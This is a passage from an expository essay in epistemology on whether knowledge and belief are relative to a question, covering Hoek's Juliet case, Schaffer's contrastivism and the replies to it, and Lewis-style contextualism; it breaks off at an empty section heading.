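# Question-relative knowledge and belief: does what someone knows depend on the question being asked?

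## What it means for knowledge to depend on a question

Over the last two decades, a number of philosophers have argued that a person knows a proposition only relative to a question, so she may know it as the answer to one question but not as the answer to another. Several of them hold the same about belief. Epistemologists usually treat knowledge as a relation between only a person and a proposition. The question-relative view goes back at least to Fred Dretske, who proposed in 1970 that to know something is to know it within a framework of relevant alternatives.

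*Questions in Action* (Hoek 2022) gives a case that shows why someone might think knowledge depends on a question. Juliet comes home to a note saying that somebody called and sounded upset. The phone number underneath is smudged except for its last four digits, 6300. She recognises Romeo's number at once and goes to his house. Nobody answers the door, so she runs to a phone booth, dials the first six digits, and realises she does not remember the last four.

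Whether Juliet knows that Romeo's number ends in 6300 seems to depend on the question. If the question is whose number ends in 6300, she seems to know, since she answered it without hesitation and crossed town because of her answer. If the question is what the last four digits of Romeo's number are, she seems not to know. Hoek's point is that nothing about her need have changed between the two questions, since she could recognise the digits all along but could not recall them. Nor does she know one fact and lack another, because "Romeo" cannot be a correct answer to the first question while "6300" is an incorrect answer to the second.

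### Propositions, questions and answers

Stating the view exactly requires a few definitions. A possible world is a complete way that things might be. A proposition is the set of possible worlds in which it is true. A proposition *p* entails a proposition *q* when every world in *p* is also in *q* (*p* ⊆ *q*), and their conjunction is the set of worlds they share (*p* ∩ *q*).

Most of these authors treat a question as a partition, which divides possible worlds into groups, called cells, so that each world falls into exactly one. Two worlds share a cell when the question has the same complete answer in both. "What is the month?" sorts the worlds into twelve cells, and "What is the date?" sorts them into 365, ignoring leap years. Each cell is a complete answer. Hoek also counts any collection of cells as an answer, so "it is June or July" is a partial answer to the question about the month.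 "It is the 14th" is not, because every month's cell contains some worlds where it is true and others where it is false.

One question refines another when each cell of the coarser question is a union of cells of the finer. For example, "what is the date?" refines "what is the month?" because each month is a union of dates. Anyone who has the complete answer to the finer question also has the complete answer to the coarser one, but not vice versa. In many pairs of questions, such as "what day of the week is it?" and "what is the month?", neither refines the other. These two can still be combined into a single question with 84 cells that refines both.

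With Juliet's two questions, too, a complete answer to one can leave the other open. The digits of Romeo's number don't settle whether somebody else's number has the same ending. A full list of the people whose numbers end in 6300 doesn't settle what Romeo's digits are if he is not on it. The proposition that his number ends in 6300 completely answers the question about his digits and partially answers the question about whose number it is.

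A question need not cover every possible world. For example, "Does Jones live in Italy, in Spain, or in Germany?" (from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions*) presupposes that Jones lives in one of those countries. Someone who replies that he lives in none of them corrects the question instead of answering it. Jovićević's *A Semantics for Weak, Question-Sensitive Belief* therefore defines a question as a partition of a set of worlds that need not include every possible world. A question's domain is the set of possibilities it covers, and its grain is how finely it divides them.

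Partitions do not fit every question in ordinary language. One example is "if Ann is coming, will Bill come too?" The natural answers are "if Ann comes, Bill will" and "if Ann comes, Bill won't", and on one standard reading both are true in any world where Ann stays at home. Because these answers overlap, they cannot be cells of a partition. Linguists have built more flexible theories for such cases, but the cases matter little to the debate about knowledge, which still generally uses partitions.

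### The standard picture and the two closure principles

The usual formal account of knowledge descends from the logician Jaakko Hintikka. For each world *w* there is a set of worlds *R*(*w*) that the person's knowledge in *w* leaves open. She knows *p* in *w* just in case *p* is true in all of them:

*R*(*w*) ⊆ *p*

Belief works the same way, with the worlds that a person's beliefs leave open. The one difference is that her beliefs may rule out the actual world, whereas her knowledge cannot, because nobody can know a falsehood. For example, a patient who wakes in hospital and sees a calendar turned to July may be left with 31 possible dates. She knows that it is July, since all of those dates are in July, but she does not know that it is the 14th, since the other 30 dates are still possible.

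This picture implies two principles about deduction. If *R*(*w*) lies inside *p*, and *p* lies inside *q*, then *R*(*w*) lies inside *q*, so anyone who knows something knows whatever it entails. And if *R*(*w*) lies inside both *p* and *q*, it lies inside their overlap, so anyone who knows several things knows their conjunction.

Stated that simply, both principles are false of human beings. A mathematical theorem is true in every possible world, so on this picture every infant knows it. Philosophers therefore weaken the principles to allow for the reasoning people have to do. From here on, single-premise closure is the principle that whoever knows something is in a position to know whatever it entails, and conjunction closure is the principle that whoever knows several things is in a position to know all of them together. Alspector-Kelly, in *Epistemic Closure*, spells out "in a position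 to know" by saying that if someone knows *P*, and believes *Q* because *P* implies it, then she knows *Q*. Her reason for believing *Q* matters because someone could know *P*, know on a friend's word that *P* implies *Q*, and still believe *Q* out of wishful thinking. He states a parallel principle for inferences from several premises, and conjunction closure is the special case in which the conclusion is just the premises joined by "and". Conjunction closure is more open to doubt than single-premise closure, because many small risks of error can add up to a large one.

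According to single-premise closure, if a person knows *P* and sees that *Q* must be true if *P* is, then she knows *Q*. Many people find this hard to deny. Alspector-Kelly reports that even those who reject the principle concede its intuitive force, and that most philosophers treat it as the default.

The proposition that Romeo's number ends in 6300 is a single set of worlds. Whether that set contains every world Juliet's knowledge leaves open does not depend on the question being asked. Weakening closure does not help, because there is only one proposition, so there is no inference to block.

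Defenders of the standard picture can reply that Juliet knows the digits but that something in the booth stops her from using what she knows, as stage fright might. Hoek objects that if beliefs came into play so erratically, nobody could predict what other people will do from what they believe, yet people do this all the time. Juliet's behaviour is predictable: she will name Romeo if she is shown the digits, and she will be stuck if she is asked for them. That seems right, but we would expect the same pattern if she had a single piece of knowledge and trouble retrieving it when asked for the digits. So the case is something for the question-relative view to explain, but it does not by itself show that the explanation is correct.

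### Domain, grain and awareness

"It depends on the question" can mean several things, and an argument for one of them may be no argument at all for another.

What someone knows can depend on the question's domain, the set of answers it offers. Suppose there is a goldfinch in the garden. Schaffer (2007), in *Knowing the Answer*, observes that almost anyone with decent eyesight can know whether it is a goldfinch or a raven, while it may take an expert to know whether it is a goldfinch or a canary. The true answer is the same in both cases, but the observer has to rule out a different false alternative. Similarly, fewer students know the answer to a multiple-choice question when an obviously wrong option is replaced with a plausible one.

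What someone knows can also depend on how finely the question divides the possibilities, even when her evidence and the range of possibilities stay the same. In *Knowledge from Probability*, Goodman and Salow (2021) develop a theory that derives knowledge from how probable the answers to a question are. They consider ten people who each toss a fair coin until it lands heads, and what someone told only this setup can know about the results. Suppose the question is exactly how every coin will fall. The most likely outcome is that all ten land heads on the first toss. Its probability is only 1 in 1,024, but every other exact outcome is less likely, so it would be odd to rule out this one and keep the rest. She therefore does not know that there will be any tails. If the question is instead how many tails there will be in total, "none" is far less likely than "eight" or "nine", each of which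 has a probability of about 9 per cent. If she may rule out the least likely answers as long as those remaining have a combined probability of at least 75 per cent, she believes that there will be at least five tails, and she knows it if the total turns out to be one of the most likely.

A question's domain and its grain can vary independently. Adding canaries to a question about goldfinches and ravens enlarges its domain, while dividing the ravens into males and females makes its grain finer without changing the domain. Schaffer holds that dividing the false answers further makes no difference to knowledge, because one has to eliminate all of them however they are grouped. On Goodman and Salow's theory it can make a good deal of difference, because each of the resulting answers is less probable than the original. Juliet's case is more like the coin case than the bird case. Her two questions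 can cover the same possibilities but divide them differently, with neither division finer than the other.

Finally, it may matter whether the person has considered the question at all. Mandelkern (2026) discusses a case from Robert Stalnaker in the course notes *Mind & Language*. An absent-minded detective believes that the butler did it and has overlooked the chauffeur. The question is whether he also believes that the chauffeur did not do it. If there was only one culprit, his belief about the butler entails that the chauffeur is innocent. But he has never considered the chauffeur, and if he did, he might change his mind about the butler. On Seth Yalcin's account, which ties each state of belief to a way of dividing up the possibilities, the detective has a view on whether it was the butler but no view on whether it was the butler, the chauffeur or neither.

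Mandelkern points out that if awareness were all that mattered, a simpler theory would do. On that theory, a report of someone's belief is true or false only if he is aware of the relevant question, and the standard picture applies whenever he is. The question would have no further influence on which worlds are open to him. Mandelkern offers a second example against this theory. William III believes that he will not fight a war with France. Does he believe that he will not fight a *nuclear* war with France? Some people feel that the answer is plainly no, but the simpler theory makes the report neither true nor false. This is a rather delicate judgement to rest a theory on. Juliet's case is better evidence against the simpler theory. In the phone booth she has raised the question of Romeo's last four digits and can think of little else, but she still cannot answer it.

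### The word, the relation and the state of mind

The claim that knowledge depends on a question is also ambiguous about what depends on the question. This could be the word "know", the relation the word stands for, or the knower's state of mind.

The thesis about the word is a form of contextualism. Contextualists hold that a sentence such as "Smith knows that the flight stops in Chicago" expresses different propositions in different conversations, much as "I'm hungry" does when different people say it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Contextualism* (2007) retells a well-known example of Stewart Cohen's. Smith looks at his itinerary and says he knows that his flight stops in Chicago. Two people with an important meeting there overhear him, worry about misprints and late changes, and agree that he does not really know. According to contextualists, both parties may be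 right, even though nothing about Smith has changed, because the overhearers use "know" with a higher standard. Contextualism is a view about sentences that contain the word "know", and leaves open what knowledge itself is like.

Most contextualists say that the standard for knowledge varies, rising with the practical stakes or with the doubts that people have raised. They need not mention questions, but a contextualist view can be close to one that does. David Lewis proposed in 1996 that someone knows *P* when her evidence eliminates every possibility in which *P* is false, where "every" covers only the possibilities that may not properly be ignored in the conversation. His proposal is close to the standard picture with a domain that shifts between conversations. Goodman and Salow make knowledge vary with the question itself. For them, conjunction closure holds as long as the question stays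 the same. Most contextualists likewise hold that closure applies within a single context, since an argument that changes the meaning of "know" halfway through is not a fair test of closure.

The thesis about the relation is that "knows" picks out the same relation in every context. Schaffer argues for this in *From Contextualism to Contrastivism*, rejecting the idea that the word picks out different properties in different contexts. He also argues that the relation has three places, where philosophers had counted two. The verb "prefer" is similar. "Ann prefers tea" leaves out what she prefers it to, which may be coffee in one conversation and whisky in another, but "prefer" means the same thing in both. In his later paper the third place holds a question, so that a person knows *p* as the answer to *Q*. The sentence "she knows that *p*" does not mention *Q*, so its truth still varies with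 the question the conversation supplies. Schaffer regards it as a merely verbal matter whether to call this contextualism, but the difference in structure is real. On his view, someone who states the question in full removes this source of variation and reports a fact about the knower that holds whoever is talking.

Hoek's thesis is about the mind. He takes what a person believes to be an answer paired with the question it answers, and having that belief means being disposed to act on it when facing that question. This could be true even if the words "know" and "believe" meant the same thing in every context. Conversely, a contextualist about these words could think that each person has a single unified body of information, which speakers describe differently as their interests change. Some philosophers hold both theses. Holguín, for example, defends the claims that thinking is sensitive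 to questions and that the word "thinks" is sensitive to context.

The distinction affects what counts as evidence. Judgements about whether it is right to say that Smith knows are primarily evidence about the word "know", and a critic can accept them all and still deny that anyone's mind is organised by questions. Juliet's trouble in the phone booth is a different kind of evidence. She is alone and nobody is saying whether she knows anything, so no theory of what other people mean by "know" could explain why she stops dialling after six digits.

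## Knowing who, what and whether: Schaffer's argument

Juliet's trouble in the phone booth is evidence about a mind. Schaffer's argument in *Knowing the Answer* starts from language, and in particular from reports that someone knows who is speaking, what time it is, or whether a bird is a goldfinch. These reports mention a question openly, and Schaffer thinks epistemologists have neglected them in favour of "she knows that *p*". (A Google search gave him about four times as many hits for knowledge-wh as for knowledge-that, 58.6 million to 14.5 million.) His argument goes like this:

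1. On the received view, knowing who, what or whether is just knowing the proposition that happens to be the true answer.
2. Different questions can have the same true answer.
3. So if the received view is right, anyone who knows the answer to one of these questions knows the answer to the others.
4. But people can know the answer to one of them and not to another.
5. So the received view is wrong, and the natural repair is to say that a person knows *p* as the true answer to a question *Q*.
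6. "Know" means the same thing in "knows whether" and "knows that".
7. So someone who knows that *p* also knows it as the answer to a question.

### The received view and convergent questions

Schaffer calls the received view reductive, because it treats knowledge-wh as nothing more than knowledge-that. If the car is on Main Street, then knowing where the car is amounts to knowing that it is on Main Street. In general:

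*s* knows the answer to *Q* if and only if *s* knows *p*, where *p* is the true answer to *Q*

Jaakko Hintikka, David Lewis, James Higginbotham and others have held versions of this view. Schaffer grants that it is plausible and elegant, since it leaves one kind of knowledge instead of two. But he thinks it rests on two assumptions that nobody has argued for. One is that "she knows that *p*" is the basic way to report knowledge, and the other is that such a report relates only a person and a proposition.

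Suppose that George W. Bush, the American president when Schaffer was writing, is on television. We can ask whether the person on screen is Bush or the pop star Janet Jackson. We can also ask whether it is Bush or Will Ferrell, a comedian who impersonates him. Schaffer calls questions like these convergent because they have the same true answer, that Bush is on television. On the reductive view, a viewer knows the answer to either question if and only if she knows that Bush is on television, so she cannot know one answer without the other. This creates the problem of convergent knowledge, because almost anyone can tell Bush from Janet Jackson, but if the impersonation is good enough, perhaps only Laura Bush can tell her husband from Will Ferrell.

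The goldfinch in the garden raises the same problem, since the raven question and the canary question are convergent too. Schaffer adds a third question, whether the goldfinch is in the garden or at the neighbour's. This one is neither harder nor easier than the others, because it is about land rather than birds. The homeowner may know where her garden ends without being able to tell a goldfinch from a canary, and a visiting ornithologist may be in the opposite position. So we can't explain the differences by saying that some convergent questions require more of the same evidence.

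The word "whether" only makes the options explicit, so the argument doesn't depend on it. If everyone takes it for granted that either Bush or Jackson is on television, then "who is on television?" has the same two possible answers. We can construct more cases by keeping a question's true answer and changing the false ones.

### Do the questions really have the same answer?

Brogaard (2009), in *What Mary Did Yesterday*, objects that the reductive view does not make the two television reports equivalent. If Janet Jackson had been on television, a viewer could have known whether it was Bush or Jackson, but nobody could have known whether it was Bush or Ferrell, because it would have been neither. This is right, but it doesn't help the reductive view much. Steglich-Petersen points out in *Knowing the Answer to a Loaded Question* that Schaffer needs only the claim that the two reports are both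 true or both false when Bush is on television, and Brogaard accepts that the reductive view implies this.

Jesper Kallestrup replies in *Knowledge-wh and the problem of convergent knowledge* (2009) that such questions can have more than one true answer, so a defender of the reductive view can pair each question with a different proposition. Tweedt (2018), in *Solving the Problem of Nearly Convergent Knowledge*, explains how this works in the bird example. The answer to the first question is that the bird is a goldfinch and not a raven, and the answer to the second is that it is a goldfinch and not a canary. These are different propositions, so it seems someone could know one without knowing the other.

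Schaffer replied in 2009 that this still leaves the novice's knowledge too close to the expert's. A novice who knows that the bird is a goldfinch and not a raven can work out that it is a goldfinch. She also knows that no goldfinch is a canary, so she can conclude that it is a goldfinch and not a canary. She can therefore answer the expert's question without looking at the bird again. Tweedt calls this the problem of nearly convergent knowledge.

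One way to resist the argument is to deny, as Dretske did, that knowledge always extends to what it entails, which blocks the deduction. The other is to deny that the novice knew the bird was a goldfinch and say she knew only that it wasn't a raven. Maria Aloni and Paul Égré take roughly the second course in *Alternative questions and knowledge attributions* (2010). They hold that the subject in Schaffer's cases knows only a partial answer, and that the ambiguity of "knowing the answer" hides this.

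Tweedt proposes that the answer to "is it a goldfinch rather than a raven?" is the conditional "if the bird is a goldfinch or a raven, it is a goldfinch." We leave out the "if" clause in conversation because everyone takes it for granted. Knowing this conditional does not put the novice in a position to know the answer to the canary question, which is "if the bird is a goldfinch or a canary, it is a goldfinch." Knowledge can therefore remain a relation between a person and a proposition.

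This solves the problem, but the novice ends up knowing very little. If we read the conditional as logicians usually do, it is false only when the bird is a raven, so knowing it is just knowing that the bird isn't a raven. A novice looking at a canary could know that too. Most of us would say that if the bird is a goldfinch, and she knows whether it is a goldfinch or a raven, she knows that it is a goldfinch. Tweedt has to say that she may not know this.

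Tweedt thinks Schaffer's view has a worse problem. Suppose the novice knows that the bird is a goldfinch, and an ornithologist then says that it might be an exotic canary. We would expect either the novice to have some reason for doubt or the ornithologist to be wrong. But if the novice knows only that it is a goldfinch rather than a raven, the ornithologist has raised a different issue, and neither of them has any reason to reconsider. Schaffer could reply that the ornithologist has changed the question, so the novice can no longer truly say "I know it's a goldfinch". That explains why she should stop saying it, but the doubt still doesn't affect what she knew before, and Tweedt finds this hard to accept.

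### Are the judgements about knowledge right?

Someone who thinks that the two bird questions have the same answer, and that knowing it is all that matters, must say that the novice knows the answer to both or to neither. Either verdict goes against how most people would describe her. Schaffer says that nearly everyone he asked shared his judgements, from undergraduates to epistemologists who favour the reductive view, though he had not yet run a proper survey. (Later experiments, on a detective who knows who committed a theft but not what was stolen, broadly support him.)

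He also argues that the pattern is clearer with related verbs. Suppose he left his keys on the table. He can't remember whether he left them on the table or by the phone, but he does remember that he didn't leave them in the fridge. Then "I forgot whether I left my keys on the table or by the phone" is true, and "I forgot whether I left my keys on the table or in the fridge" is false. Yet on a reductive account of forgetting, both would mean that he forgot that he left them on the table. His other reason for trusting the judgements is that we use "know" to pick out people who have the evidence, or who can answer a question. Who these people are depends on the question, so the word would be badly suited to this use if whether it applied to someone didn't also depend on the question.

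A defender of the reductive view could accept that "she knows whether it is Bush or Ferrell" sounds wrong when said of an ordinary viewer, but insist that it is true. Perhaps it sounds wrong only because it suggests something false, that the viewer has special evidence that it isn't Ferrell. Philosophers of language call such a suggestion a conversational implicature. For example, someone who says that some of the guests have left suggests that others are still there, but can cancel the suggestion by adding that they have all left. Schaffer replies that the suggestion about Ferrell can't be cancelled, because it is absurd to claim to know whether it is Bush or Ferrell and then add that one has no evidence that it isn't Ferrell.

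This test is weaker evidence than it looks, because the added remark would also be absurd if knowing that it is Bush always required some evidence against Ferrell. Schaffer's other reply is better. A misleading suggestion could explain why we avoid saying that the viewer knows whether it is Bush or Ferrell. But we also say that she *doesn't* know, which would be false on this explanation.

John Hawthorne has suggested that the question may provide evidence. If someone asks whether the bird is a goldfinch or a raven, the person she asks may infer that it isn't a canary. Schaffer answers that the subject doesn't have to hear the question. For example, when we decide whom to email with a question, we judge who knows the answer before any of them has read the question. The subject doesn't have to trust the question either, since a student can play along with a teacher's question without believing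 that its options are the only ones.

In Steglich-Petersen's version of this idea, the subject does not have to hear anything. "Ann has stopped smoking" presupposes, or takes for granted, that Ann used to smoke. Similarly, "Sally knows whether there is a goldfinch in the garden or a raven" presupposes that there is one or the other. Steglich-Petersen argues that it also presupposes that Sally knows this. So when we judge the sentence, we imagine a Sally who already knows that the bird is one of the two, and a glance is enough for her to know that it is a goldfinch. When the sentence has "canary" in place of "raven", we imagine a Sally who already knows that the bird is a goldfinch or a canary. A glance isn't enough for her to tell which, so she does not know that it is a goldfinch. On this account, the reductive view gives the right result in both cases, and the mistake is to treat two Sallys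 with different information as one.

Steglich-Petersen's diagnosis is the most serious challenge to Schaffer's judgements, and we can test it by spelling out what Sally does not know. Suppose she can see that the bird isn't a raven but thinks it may well be a canary. On Schaffer's view she can still know whether it is a goldfinch or a raven, since she can rule out the only false option. It is at least as natural to say that she knows it isn't a raven but doesn't know what it is. The forgetting case has the same structure, since the speaker can't rule out having left his keys by the phone. It is natural for him to say that he has forgotten where he left them, though he knows he didn't leave them in the fridge. Judgements about cases like these are much less firm than the ones Schaffer begins with.

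Brogaard also thinks that we are comparing different situations, but she attributes the difference to a change in the standard for knowledge. She first argues that if the standard stays the same, anyone who knows that Bush is on television also knows whether it is Bush or Ferrell. The viewer can deduce "Bush or Ferrell is on television" from "Bush is on television". Schaffer accepts that when *p* is true, someone knows that *p* if and only if they know whether *p*, so Brogaard concludes that the viewer knows whether Bush or Ferrell is on television.

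That conclusion is ambiguous. Lewis pointed out that Holmes might know that either Green or Scarlet did it without knowing which. He then knows whether the culprit is one of those two, but not whether it was Green or Scarlet. Brogaard considers this distinction and thinks that applying the same principle a second time overcomes it. But if it did, we could also show that Holmes knows which of them did it. Schaffer would also object to the deduction, since his rules for reasoning with contrastive knowledge do not allow swapping Jackson for Ferrell.

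Her positive explanation is that mentioning Ferrell makes us apply a high standard, while mentioning Jackson leaves the standard low. If the standard stayed fixed, the two questions would be equally hard. But we can say in a single sentence that a viewer knows whether it is Bush or Jackson but not whether it is Bush or Ferrell, so the standard would have to change mid-sentence. The question about the neighbour's garden is a bigger problem for her explanation, because it differs from the bird questions without being more or less demanding.

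### Knowing *p* as the answer to *Q*

Schaffer proposes to fix this by making the question part of the knowledge relation. He replaces the reductive view's *K*(*s*, *p*) with *K*(*s*, *p*, *Q*), which means that *s* knows *p* as the true answer to *Q*. To know whether the bird is a goldfinch or a raven is to know that it is a goldfinch, as the answer to that question. He takes this to be equivalent to knowing that it is a goldfinch rather than a raven. In general, the contrast is the disjunction of the question's false answers.

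The equivalence is not quite exact when there are several false answers. Suppose Sam is five feet tall. One question offers the options "under six feet", "six to seven feet" and "over seven feet". Another has the same first option but divides the heights above six feet into three bands. These are different questions, so strictly there are two states of knowledge, but both involve the same contrast, that Sam is six feet tall or more. Schaffer calls the difference "epistemically inert". That is reasonable if knowledge requires eliminating every false option, but not if one may dismiss an option because it is improbable, as Goodman and Salow allow.

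Schaffer gives three arguments for including the question. It solves the problem of convergent knowledge, because knowing *p* as the answer to one question is no longer the same as knowing it as the answer to another. It also fits the way we use "know" to find people who can answer a question. The third argument consists of three linguistic tests, which he admits are fallible but finds persuasive because they agree:

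- If Ann knows where the car is, it follows that there is a question she knows the answer to.
- If Ann knows when Napoleon was born, and when he was born is a historical question, then she knows the answer to a historical question.
- In "I know why the sky is blue. I had wondered about it for years", the word "it" can refer to the question.

Brogaard replies that we would find all of this even if the question were not part of the meaning of such a sentence. It is enough that every clause like "where the car is" corresponds to a question, and that whoever knows where the car is knows the answer to it. That seems right about the first two tests, since anyone with the reductive view would also accept those inferences. The tests are consistent with Schaffer's proposal, but most of the support for it has to come from the cases.

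Brogaard herself gives a case that supports Schaffer. John is upset because Mary left the party. Alice knows that Mary left but thinks John is upset because he failed logic. If "Mary left" is the answer to "why is John upset?", then on the reductive view Alice knows why John is upset, which is plainly false. On Schaffer's view, she knows that Mary left, but not as the answer to that question. A defender of the reductive view can reply that the answer is really "John is upset because Mary left", which Alice does not believe. Brogaard finds this implausible, because "Mary left" is a good answer to the question.

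Brogaard also has a complaint against Schaffer. Suppose a woman says "I know who stole my car", believing that Henry did it, when the thief was John, a man she has never heard of. On Schaffer's account, her sentence expresses the false proposition that she knows that John stole it, but it is hard to see how she could have said anything about John. Brogaard recognizes that Schaffer could avoid this by holding that the sentence expresses only that there is *some* proposition the woman knows as an answer to the question. Her complaint is therefore about how he states his view, and he can keep the question as part of the knowledge relation.

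Brogaard offers an alternative analysis that doesn't refer to a question. She compares "John knows what Mary did" with "what Mary did was feed the dog", where "what Mary did" seems to describe an action. On her view, it also describes an action after "knows", so the first sentence means that John knows of some action that it is what Mary did. This gives the right result for Alice, since she doesn't know of any reason that it is why John is upset. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Meghan Masto objects that the analysis doesn't extend to "wonder", which takes the same clauses. "John wonders what is on the mat" doesn't mean that there is some particular thing John wonders about in this way.

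Masto had earlier proposed that knowing who someone is requires being able to choose or recognise the right answer from a set of possible answers supplied by the context. This handles the television case well, since it is easier to pick Bush out of a set containing Jackson than one containing Ferrell. Masto's account treats knowledge-wh as an ability and, like Schaffer's, makes the options matter. But if we applied the same test to "what", Juliet would be an awkward case. She would recognise 6300 if someone read her the possible endings, yet in the phone booth she doesn't seem to know what the digits are.

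The encyclopedia also describes a case from B. R. George. Janna and Rupert each know that Newstopia sells Italian newspapers, but Rupert also falsely believes that PaperWorld does. George argues that Janna knows where one can buy an Italian newspaper and Rupert doesn't, although they know the same true answers. The case counts against the reductive view, and it is just as hard for Schaffer to explain, because Rupert seems to know about Newstopia as an answer to the same question. Whether someone knows where to buy a newspaper may depend on their false beliefs as well as on what they know.

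Kallestrup raises a different objection, that Schaffer's view draws too many distinctions. Two reports of knowledge-wh can seem equivalent and yet involve different contrasts. For instance, adding "grand piano" to the options "goldfinch" and "raven" changes the contrast, but anyone who could answer the first question could easily answer the second. Schaffer can say that these are two pieces of knowledge that people always have together. This is fairly harmless, though it means people have many more pieces of knowledge than we would ordinarily count.

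### From "knows whether" to "knows that"

Schaffer extends the argument from knowledge-wh to knowledge-that by arguing that "know" has a single meaning. Many other verbs, such as "forget", "discover" and "learn", also combine with both wh-clauses and that-clauses, which would be a strange coincidence if each verb were ambiguous. French and German have two verbs for "know", but they use the same one for knowing that and knowing whether. A single "know" can also govern both kinds of clause at once, as in "I know what time it is, and that I promised to cook dinner". If "know" always stands for the same relation, and that relation has a place for a question in "knows whether", then it also has one in "knows that".

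The evidence that "know" has a single meaning is good, but a defender of the reductive view can argue in the other direction that because "knows that" relates a person to a proposition, "knows whether" must do so too. Some linguists do this by taking "whether it is raining" to stand for a proposition, namely the true answer. So the single meaning of "know" shows only that either both kinds of knowledge are relative to a question or neither is, and we need the convergent cases to determine which.

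Schaffer also has direct evidence about "knows that". Suppose a speaker who can tell goldfinches from ravens but not from canaries says "I know that there is a goldfinch in the garden". This seems true if the question is whether the bird is a goldfinch or a raven, but false if the question is whether it is a goldfinch or a canary. Schaffer had already argued in *From Contextualism to Contrastivism* that such sentences contain a hidden place for the alternatives. Suppose Mikey can tell Coke from Sprite but not from Pepsi. "On every test, Mikey knows that the drink is Coke" can mean that he knows it is Coke rather than Sprite on the first test, Coke rather than Pepsi on the second, and so on. One fixed standard for the whole conversation could not produce this reading, because the alternatives change from test to test within a single sentence.

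Schaffer does not extend the view to belief. In a footnote to *Knowing the Answer*, he says that belief, unlike knowledge, does not include a question. His evidence is that "Ann believes that *p*" does not imply that there is a question Ann believes the answer to. But by "the answer" he means the true answer, so the inference fails whenever Ann's belief is false, whether or not belief includes a question. If the conclusion is instead that there is a question on which Ann has a view, the inference seems to hold.

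Schaffer's exception for belief also fits badly with his own examples if, as most philosophers think, knowing something requires believing it. In one example, Sally can see that the bird is not a raven but thinks it may be a canary. If belief is not relative to a question, she doesn't believe that it is a goldfinch, so she can't know that it is one, even as the answer to whether it is a goldfinch or a raven. Schaffer would have to say either that she can know this without believing it or that she doesn't know it after all. Hoek, who makes belief itself relative to a question, can say that she believes it is a goldfinch when the question is whether it is a goldfinch or a raven, but has no settled belief about whether it is a goldfinch or a canary.

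## How conversation supplies the question: the semantics of "know" and the survey evidence

If Schaffer is right, the truth of a sentence like "Ann knows that there is a goldfinch in the garden" depends on a question that the conversation supplies. This idea grew out of contextualism, although many contextualists thought that conversations differ in how much evidence knowledge requires, not in which question the speakers are trying to settle.

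### Standards that rise and fall

Keith DeRose's bank case, published in 1992, works much like the case of Smith's itinerary. A couple drive past their bank on a Friday and see long queues. The husband says he knows the bank will be open the next day, because he was there on a Saturday two weeks ago. If little depends on whether the bank will be open, his claim seems true. But suppose a large cheque will bounce unless they pay in their wages before Monday, and his wife points out that banks can change their hours. If he then says he doesn't know, that seems true.

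Early contextualists often compared "know" to adjectives like "tall" and "flat", as Blome-Tillmann recounts in *Gradability and Knowledge*. A man can be tall for a jockey without being tall for a basketball player, and perhaps evidence can be good enough for knowledge in one conversation but not in another. Jason Stanley objected that "know", unlike "tall", doesn't combine with "very" and has no comparative. Van Rooij (2014) accepts this difference in *Knowledge Attributions in Context of Decision Problems*. Blome-Tillmann keeps contextualism but gives up the comparison.

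A single standard also rises or falls for every claim at once. In *Contrastive Knowledge Surveyed*, Schaffer and Knobe (2012) imagine that Kate has equally good evidence that it is 11:45 and that she is on Main Street. If knowledge just requires a certain amount of evidence, then in any one conversation she knows both or neither. But if somebody wonders whether her watch has broken in the last hour, we may doubt that she knows the time without doubting that she knows what street she is on.

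### Lewis's rules

David Lewis's version of contextualism avoids this problem because the conversation determines which possibilities of error count. *Elusive knowledge* (1996) begins with a puzzle. It sounds contradictory to say that someone knows something but has not eliminated every possibility that she is wrong. Yet if knowledge requires eliminating all of them, we know almost nothing, because nobody can eliminate the possibility of a perfect hallucination.

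Lewis's solution depends on how people use the word "every". Someone in a pub who says that every glass is empty is ignoring most of the glasses in the world. In the same way, when Lewis says that a person knows something only if her evidence eliminates every possibility of error, "every" leaves out the possibilities that the speakers are properly ignoring. Her evidence eliminates any possibility in which her experiences or memories would differ from her actual ones. It therefore can't eliminate the possibility of a perfect hallucination, but speakers can usually ignore that possibility.

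He does not think that knowledge is true belief with enough justification, so he can't say that some conversations require more justification than others. The owner of one ticket in a fair lottery doesn't know that it will lose, however many tickets there are, even though a larger lottery gives her more justification for thinking so. People often know whose face they are seeing without being able to say how they know.

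Four of Lewis's rules say which possibilities we may not ignore:

- *Actuality.* We may never ignore the possibility that actually obtains. This is why nobody can know a falsehood.
- *Belief.* We may not ignore a possibility to which the subject gives, or ought to give, a high enough degree of belief. What counts as high enough may depend on the stakes, but even jurors in a murder trial may ignore the possibility that a well-trained dog fired the gun.
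- *Resemblance.* If we may not ignore one possibility, we may not ignore another that saliently resembles it. Some lottery ticket will actually win, and the possibility that it is hers is just like the possibility that it is any other.
- *Attention.* If the speakers are attending to a possibility, then they aren't ignoring it, so they can't be properly ignoring it.

Other rules let us ignore possibilities. For instance, we may usually assume that perception, memory and testimony are working properly.

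The stakes matter to Lewis too, but they work by adding possibilities. The Rule of Attention has the most striking consequences, because anyone can stop an ascription of knowledge from being true just by drawing attention to a far-fetched possibility. Lewis welcomes this as an explanation of why sceptical arguments seem irresistible while we are thinking about them. He adds that speakers can agree to drop a possibility, for example when someone raised suspicions about a butler by mistake. He is less sure what happens when they don't agree. If a defence lawyer brings up a far-fetched story that the jurors would rather ignore, there may be no definite answer to whether they know the accused is guilty.

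### The question under discussion

Van Elswyk objects in *What the metasemantics of know is not* that Lewis's rules do not pick out a single set of possibilities in each conversation, and so do not predict when a knowledge ascription will change from true to false. Schaffer's proposal does better because it can use a notion that linguists already need. Many linguists think that at each point a conversation has a question under discussion, which someone may have asked aloud or the speakers may have taken up without saying so. As van Elswyk states the proposal, a proposition is a relevant alternative to *p* if it entails that *p* is false and at least partially answers that question. Mentioning a strange possibility then makes no difference unless it changes what the speakers are trying to find out.

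Van Elswyk accepts that this makes predictions but argues that some of them are wrong. Suppose Sue has said that Ari hosted a party, and a friend wants to know whether to believe her. The friend asks, "Does Sue know that Ari hosted a party?" and another friend replies that she does. The question has two answers, that Sue knows and that she doesn't, and neither entails that Ari did not host a party. So there are no relevant alternatives for Sue to eliminate, however poor her evidence is.

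Schaffer could reply that the friends are also trying to find out whether Ari hosted a party, and that this larger question supplies the alternatives. That seems right about this case, but it makes the proposal less predictive, because a conversation often addresses several questions at once and the theory now needs a way to determine which one supplies the alternatives.

### "Know" as an adverb

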